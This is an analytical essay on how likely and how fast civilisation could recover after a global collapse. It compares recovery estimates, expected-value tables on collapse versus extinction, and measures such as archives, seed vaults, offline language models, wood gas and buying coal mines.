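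Geruso and Spears argue that a world with only 10 million births a year might have too few people to sustain a complex economy. People would specialise less, and there would be fewer of them to come up with ideas and share fixed costs. But Geruso and Spears admit that the 10 million figure is arbitrary. If people live for 80 years, a world with that many births has at least 800 million people. That is many times the population of Victorian Britain, so it should be enough for mid-twentieth-century industry, though perhaps not for advanced chips. The danger would come later, if the decline continued or if a catastrophe struck when the population was already small.

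It is hard to tell how much this applies to survivors of a collapse. If they kept today's ideas about family size, their numbers might never recover. But the 27 countries have schools, pensions and contraception, and parents in a farming village without these would have different reasons to have children. Geruso and Spears also cite simulations in which a group that consistently has many children takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is too long to prevent the decline they describe, but short compared with most of Rodriguez's recovery times.

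*Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the two chapters to argue against assuming recovery. It defines an irrecoverable collapse as one after which neither population nor technology ever regains its earlier level. Such a collapse might be more likely than extinction, and if it cut the number of future lives by 99.9%, it would be almost as bad for anyone who counts future lives equally. The definition is useful because it makes stagnation a separate outcome. However, the essay relies on the claim that the easily reached fossil fuels are gone, which is not true of coal.

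### A simulation in which recovery is automatic

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten imagined futures over 1,000 years. They wanted to know what fraction of the time a civilisation is active, partly because this affects how likely astronomers are to detect civilisations elsewhere. The simulation works like this:

1. Each year, technology rises by a fixed amount and resources fall by a fixed amount.
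2. Society collapses if its resources run out or a random disaster strikes.
3. It loses part of its technology and stays inactive for a set time, typically between 40 and 100 years in the futures that always collapse.
4. It starts again with a set fraction of its original resources, typically between 10 and 35% in those futures.

In seven of the ten futures, society collapsed in all 200 runs. The share of time that society was active ranged from 38% in a low-impact society called "Living with the Land" to 91% in one that expands its technology aggressively.

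These percentages follow almost directly from the numbers that Blanco and colleagues chose, which they say are "not based on empirical observation". Living with the Land starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. It then stays inactive for 100 years and starts again with 60 units, which last 24 years. If this pattern of inactivity and restart repeats until year 1,000, the total is 384 active years, or 38%, which can be calculated by hand. The simulation adds random variation around this result.

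The model by Blanco and colleagues can't show whether industry would return, because it assumes that society always restarts after a set time. They report that the share of technology that survives a collapse has a negligible effect on their results. This is because technology in their equations doesn't affect how fast society uses resources, how likely it is to collapse or how long it stays inactive. If human capability comes mainly from accumulated technology, the model leaves out the main reason to expect a slow recovery, the loss of know-how.

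Blanco and colleagues conclude that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as preventing disasters. In most of the futures that collapse, the rate of resource use and the fraction of resources restored have the largest effects. But they tested rates of use from 0.1 to 2.5 units a year, a 25-fold range. At 0.1 units a year, Living with the Land would last 6,000 years before its first collapse. The finding depends on how much real societies could vary these two values, which the simulation doesn't address.

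### Is recovery the right target?

A society that regained mid-twentieth-century technology would also regain the ability to build nuclear weapons. Because Rodriguez's draft considers only natural causes of extinction during recovery, one reader takes it to define recovery implicitly as a return to about 1945, when people first had weapons that might destroy civilisation. People who care about the very long run may also want to know whether the new civilisation would survive after that point.

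Suppose that the dangerous period lasts 120 years, from the first such weapons until people have spread so widely, perhaps to other planets, that no single catastrophe could end civilisation. If the risk of collapse is 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through is 0.999^120, or 89%. If a rebuilt civilisation progresses at a quarter of the speed because earlier people took the best ores and fuels, its dangerous period lasts 480 years.

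| How much slower progress is | Years of danger | Chance of getting through at 0.1% a year | At 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 120 | 89% | 70% |
| 4 times slower | 480 | 62% | 24% |
| 16 times slower | 1,920 | 15% | 0.3% |

On the same assumptions, present civilisation is about 80 years into its dangerous period and has a 96% chance of surviving the remaining 40. If a collapse reduced that chance to 15%, someone who cared only about civilisation surviving this period would consider the collapse about 85% as bad as extinction, even if recovery were certain.

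The calculation depends heavily on how much shortages would slow progress, which nobody has measured. A 16-fold slowdown seems too pessimistic for a collapse this century, because survivors would have coal, scrap and books. It could be more realistic after several collapses.

The calculation also assumes that slower progress leaves the yearly risk unchanged. A society that struggles to make steel may also build fewer missiles. If progress were four times slower and the yearly risk were four times lower, the chance of getting through the dangerous period would still be 89%. But a society could stay poor and still have enough weapons to destroy itself, in which case a longer dangerous period would make that chance much lower.

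Survivors' values could matter as much as their resources. Another reader of the draft worries that a disaster might favour less trusting people, or that the rebuilt society would have worse values and build them permanently into artificial intelligence. They guess that a global catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 10%. Like MacAskill's figures, this estimate is a judgement, but it covers losses that would remain even if industry returned.

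### Why the estimates differ

The estimates can look like rival answers to one question, but they start from different losses and aim at different kinds of recovery.

| Estimate | What people have lost | What counts as recovery | Could people be stuck for good? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | Farming and industry | An industrial society | Only if they die out | 100 to 33,000 years, with odds of 97 to 99.99% |
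| Sum of past stages | Farming and industry | A rich industrial society | No | About 5,000 years |
| MacAskill | Civilisation | The return of civilisation | Yes | 95% or more, or below 90% without easy fossil fuels |
| Alexandrie and Eden | People, and sometimes land and machines | The population there would otherwise have been | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Blanco and colleagues | Resources and some technology | Having resources again | No | Certain, after a delay they chose |

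Recovery time depends most obviously on how much is lost. West Germany and Japan recovered from the Second World War within a few years. At the other extreme, if survivors lost farming, they would need about 2,000 years to regain it according to the estimate that adds up the lengths of past stages, but only a few years according to Rodriguez. Rodriguez's view is more convincing if survivors still have crops and seed, and the longer estimate is more realistic if they have to domesticate wild plants again.

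The definition of recovery matters most when the estimate is short. Britain took almost 200 years to get from its first factories to mid-twentieth-century technology. Including that time would nearly triple an estimate of 100 years but hardly change one of 33,000. Rodriguez doesn't use a single definition of recovery. She refers to current technology in some places, but her waiting times run only to the start of the Industrial Revolution.

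The odds that industry returns depend most on the chance that farming societies stagnate, which is hard to estimate from history. A society that has farmed for 5,000 years without industrialising might do so in the next century or never, and its past would look the same either way. The high odds of recovery therefore depend mainly on the argument that at least one group would eventually succeed. That argument is fairly strong if many separate regions still have good farmland, fuel and books, but much weaker if only one or two do.

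## Measures to protect civilisation's ability to recover

If survivors would very probably rebuild industry without help, there is less reason to spend money on helping them. A collapse would then also be much less bad than extinction, at least in the view of people who care mostly about the long-term future.

### Collapse compared with extinction

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He expected most readers to think the opposite. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction would prevent almost all of its possible history.

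Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about total happiness, most of which could lie in the future. Other people care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, where the greatest achievements may also be still to come.

The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that most people disagree with Parfit at first, but that many more agree once they consider the long-term consequences. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, attributes the initial disagreement to gut feelings.

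Parfit's ranking depends on what happens to the 1% who survive. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* adds the condition that the survivors eventually rebuild civilisation to an equivalent level. If they never do, the war destroys much of the same future that extinction would. People living in farming villages for a billion years might still have a lot of happiness, but they probably wouldn't produce much new science and couldn't deflect an asteroid.

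If survivors recover with probability r, and the new civilisation's prospects are a fraction q of the old one's, a collapse destroys a fraction 1 − rq of the expected value of the long-term future. The table assumes that failing to recover is as bad as extinction.

| Chance of recovery | Prospects after recovery | Loss compared with extinction | How many times likelier collapse must be to matter as much |
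|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | As good as before | 1% | 100 |
| 95% | As good as before | 5% | 20 |
| 95% | 90% as good | 14.5% | 7 |
| 50% | 90% as good | 55% | 1.8 |

Assuming MacAskill's 95% chance of recovery and no lasting damage, preventing extinction should come first unless collapse is at least 20 times as likely as extinction. If the chance of recovery is only 50%, or the civilisation that follows is much more dangerous, preventing collapse could easily matter more. This calculation leaves out the people who would die in the collapse, who matter whatever one thinks about the far future.

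### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from leading to extinction, either directly or because survivors never recover. The total risk is the product of three chances of failure:

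p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The figures in this table are invented.

| Layer improved | c | g | e | Total risk | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Prevention | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Response | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
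| Resilience | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 2% |

The risk of human extinction from a catastrophe is the product of three chances: that the catastrophe starts, that it reaches global scale, and that it then kills everyone. Prevention, response and resilience are layers of defence that each reduce one of these chances. Halving any one of them halves the total risk, so planners should look for the one they can halve at the lowest cost. Sometimes one layer can do little. A large asteroid strike would almost certainly have global effects, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead of on response. Where every layer could help, they recommend splitting a large budget among all three, because the first improvements to each are usually the cheapest. A small budget might do most good in a single layer.

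The last column shows that prevention and response also halve the chance of a global catastrophe, and so save lives that better resilience wouldn't. The formula leaves out this advantage. Lawrence (2023), in *Civilisation Resilience*, agrees that prevention comes first if all else is equal, but thinks resilience is often the most neglected layer. He cites an estimate of $100 billion to protect the world's electricity grids, compared with up to $50 million to prepare to meet people's basic needs without electricity. If the grid work removed all the risk of collapse and the preparations removed only 10% (an illustrative figure), the preparations would still reduce the risk 200 times as much per dollar.

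The layers can also fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence, warns that shared infrastructure, institutions or technical assumptions can undermine several safeguards at once. As a simple example of how to avoid this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest not keeping the plan for a power cut only on a computer.

### Books, archives and offline computers

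Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* (2014) explains how to restart farming, chemistry, medicine and power generation from basic materials. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Dartnell says the book's 300 pages hold only a "tiny sliver" of what survivors would need. He tried some of the techniques, and made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash. Someone who can make glass can make a lens and then a microscope, which would help to show that germs exist. Dartnell thinks germ theory is the most useful single idea to pass on.

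He also thinks existing libraries are badly organised for rebuilding, because their books may explain how a modern factory works but not how to develop one from nothing. He wants new libraries that guide readers step by step from simple to advanced technology, with different starting points for different depths of collapse and conspicuous markers to help survivors find them. Distributing copies of one book would be much cheaper. At £10 each, including delivery, a charity could give one to 100,000 libraries for £1 million.

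Some organisations have made archives that should last longer than paper. The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk is a small nickel disc that holds about 13,000 tiny pages on more than 1,500 languages. *Time, bits, and nickel* (2024), a paper on preserving digital and physical records, cites it along with the Internet Archive. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code on film in a disused Arctic coal mine. Neither the disk nor the film contains what survivors would need first, and reading the disk requires a microscope.

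Blanco and colleagues point out that survivors might not know an archive exists, or might take a long time to work out what it means. People who design warnings for nuclear waste sites face the same problem. Even readers who understood every word would lack the skills that written instructions leave out.

Offline computers would make large collections easier to search. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, tested a nine-gigabyte language model on 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered 67% of them correctly, including 88% of the science clues. It also got 65% of the clues broadcast after its training data ended, so it hadn't just memorised old answers. They imagine someone with a solar panel and a salvaged screen using such a model to find out how to purify water.

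But a quiz that tests whether a model can name things doesn't show whether it can guide someone through a procedure. A model that correctly lists copper and tin as the ingredients of bronze may not be able to explain how to cast a bearing. One science answer in eight was also wrong, and a survivor might have no safe way to find out which. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who keeps language models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses, calls them a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". The text of the English Wikipedia takes up only some tens of gigabytes, so a survivor with a working computer could have both Wikipedia and a language model.

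### Keeping skills in use

The Ise shrine in Japan shows how regular practice can preserve a craft. Carpenters rebuild its main buildings every 20 years on an empty plot beside the old ones. The custom began in 690, and the 62nd rebuilding ended in 2013. A carpenter can work on one rebuilding as an apprentice, lead the next and advise on a third. Craftspeople also remake the shrine's textiles, swords and other treasures.

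The 2013 rebuilding cost more than $500 million, so nobody could preserve thousands of industrial skills this way. It is also unclear whether the rebuilding itself preserved the craft. Civil wars interrupted it for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, much longer than a carpenter's working life, yet it resumed, presumably because carpenters had kept their skills by working on other buildings.

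Hobbyists preserve some industrial skills far more cheaply. In 2008 British enthusiasts completed Tornado, the country's first new main-line steam locomotive since 1960, for about £3 million. They had to order the boiler from a German railway works because they couldn't easily find the skill to make one in Britain. By building the locomotive, they discovered this gap while they could still buy a boiler abroad.

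### Seeds in the Arctic

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, holds more than a million seed samples from nearly every country. During Syria's civil war, researchers lost access to a seed bank near Aleppo, so in 2015 they withdrew the duplicates they had stored in the vault. They grew new seed in Lebanon and Morocco and began returning samples to Svalbard in 2017.

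Norway built the Svalbard Global Seed Vault for about 45 million kroner and later spent about 200 million improving it, after meltwater got into the entrance tunnel. If the power fails, the frozen ground should keep the seeds below freezing for a long time, but many would not last as long as they would at the usual −18°C.

A typical sample in the Svalbard seed vault has about 500 seeds, but farmers could multiply them quickly. If each wheat seed produced 20 more, 500 seeds would become four million after three harvests, roughly enough to sow one hectare. After five harvests there would be enough for about 400 hectares. But few survivors could get to Svalbard, and they would need to know which samples suited their climate. Seed banks closer to farmland would be more useful to them, and the vault was designed mainly to back up those banks.

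### Refuges and tools

In 2020 the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island countries as refuges from an extreme pandemic, with Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. They later found that Australia and New Zealand had a good chance of feeding themselves if smoke from a nuclear war dimmed the sun for years. New Zealand exports much more food than it eats and makes most of its electricity from renewable sources.

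New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and its farms run largely on imported diesel. It also imports most of its machinery, and it has about five million people, a quarter as many as Great Britain had in 1851. It would have a better chance of sustaining industry if it could keep trading with Australia.

Stocks of small, critical parts could keep machines running until people can make those parts again. If a town that couldn't make its own lathe bearings needed ten sets a year, 1,000 sets, kept greased and dry, would last it a century. At $200 a set, they would cost $200,000. The main difficulty is knowing which parts to store.

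Dartnell recommends the Global Village Construction Set, Marcin Jakubowski's project to design 50 machines simple enough for people to build and repair themselves. The machines are meant to help make one another, which should raise the set's closure, the share of its own parts that it can produce. So far, builders have completed prototypes of only some of the machines, and they still buy steel, engines and hydraulic parts from ordinary suppliers.

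Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report that Karim Jebari suggests permanently staffed, self-sufficient underground refuges, while Nick Beckstead thinks they would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some protection. Beckstead's objection is stronger for preventing extinction than for helping civilisation recover, because a submarine crew might survive a pandemic but couldn't restart a steelworks. The writer Zach Weinersmith says in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) that settlements in space are unlikely to help soon.

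### Food without sunlight and fuel without oil

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded in 2017, studies how to feed people if harvests fail worldwide. 80,000 Hours' *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone* discusses how paper mills could turn wood fibre into sugar, bacteria could turn natural gas into protein, and seaweed could grow in dim light.

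In 2024, Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated that seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war. People could eat only part of this because seaweed contains too much iodine, so the rest would go to animals and biofuel. The estimate comes from a model that assumes factories could make huge amounts of rope, and nobody has expanded seaweed farming nearly that fast.

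All three options would work best soon after a disaster, while mills, ships and gas pipelines still ran. They are therefore mainly ways to stop a food shortage from becoming a deeper collapse. They could do little for people who had already lost industry, unless those people could gather seaweed by hand.

Wood gas would help in a deeper collapse. Denkenberger and two colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a way to stretch fuel supplies after a worldwide loss of electricity. About three kilograms of dry wood can replace a litre of petrol or diesel, and mechanised farming uses perhaps 80 litres per hectare a year. A hectare of woodland that grows five tonnes of dry wood a year could therefore fuel machines on about 20 hectares of crops. Drivers would have to cut and dry the wood, accept less power and avoid breathing carbon monoxide. Most diesel engines would still need a little diesel to ignite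 the gas.

### Leaving coal in the ground

William MacAskill has suggested that philanthropists buy a coal mine and close it, which would limit climate change and leave coal for survivors of a collapse. *Should we buy coal mines?* concludes that this would cost far more than it seems. One American mine was on sale for $7.8 million, but a buyer would need more than $100 million to restore the land and compensate the owner of the coal for lost income. Retiring one of the country's 30 largest mines would cost more than $500 million. On federal land, leaseholders can't legally leave coal unmined indefinitely.

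A reader's comment on the post estimates what large-scale purchases would do for recovery:

1. There is a 2% chance of collapse over the relevant period and then a 5% chance that industry never returns, so the total risk is 1,000 in a million.
2. Doubling the fossil fuels left for survivors would remove 5% of that risk, or 50 in a million.
3. People will probably leave about 5% of minable coal in the ground anyway. Saving another 1% would increase what is left by a fifth. As coal is about half of the relevant fuel, this would remove about 5 in a million.
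4. It would cost about $500 billion, partly because other mines would increase their output.

By the same reader's estimate, government spending on clean-energy research would keep the same amount of fuel in the ground for about a twentieth of the cost. All these figures are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for buying mines to be a good way to help survivors. The case for buying mines is especially weak if the collapse happens this century, because plenty of coal would remain.

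*The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* suggests lobbying the government for a reserve instead. If the reserve were a stockpile, survivors could use the coal without having to mine it, but it would not last long. At $15 a ton, a stockpile equal to Britain's output in 1850 would cost $750 million and last a similar country one year. Piles of coal can also catch fire on their own.

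### Is recovery worth paying for?

Some people doubt that any realistic catastrophe would leave survivors who needed this kind of help. If half the world's people died, the rest would still have libraries, engineers and many working factories. If nearly everyone died, the survivors might be too few or too scattered to use a manual. Archives and tools would help most between these extremes, and it is hard to name a likely disaster that would kill more than 90% of people but not all.

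However, industry can collapse without such a high death toll, for example if electricity fails worldwide and the engineers who could restore it spend years trying to grow food. Recovery aid could also spare survivors decades of hunger and disease, even if they would have recovered without it.

The value of a cheap measure depends mostly on how often it would change the outcome. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a deep collapse this century and a 5% chance that survivors then fail to recover. If a $10 million set of manuals turned one failure in a hundred into a success, it would reduce the risk of permanent collapse by 5 in a million. Per dollar, that is 50,000 times the reduction estimated for coal mines. Even if the manuals worked a thousand times less often, they would still be a better buy than coal mines. This doesn't show that they would be better than preventing pandemics or nuclear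 war, which would also save people alive today.

Nobody knows whether one failure in a hundred is realistic, because nobody has properly tested recovery plans. Dartnell and his colleagues tried several times to interest television producers in leaving engineers and scientists on an island for a year with basic tools, to see how far they could get, but by 2022 nobody had made the programme. A smaller first trial could give twenty people a manual, a scrapyard and a season to make a working lathe. It would quickly show which instructions were wrong, but it would not fully reproduce the conditions of a collapse, because the participants would know that they could go home.

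### What governments and organisations have done

Most government preparations are for emergencies that last days or months. In 2025 the European Union advised households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. Finland stores at least six months' worth of grain, and Norway began rebuilding its own grain reserve in 2024, aiming for about three months' supply by 2029. In 1989 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency published instructions for building a simple wood-gas generator to run engines in an oil shortage.

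Governments have also worked on preventing catastrophes and preparing for them. NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. In December that year, the US Congress passed a law requiring the government to assess global catastrophic risks and plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024.

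Private funding for rebuilding has been unreliable. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay for "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild key industrial technology using only what survivors would have. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund closed. No government is known to have run such a drill.
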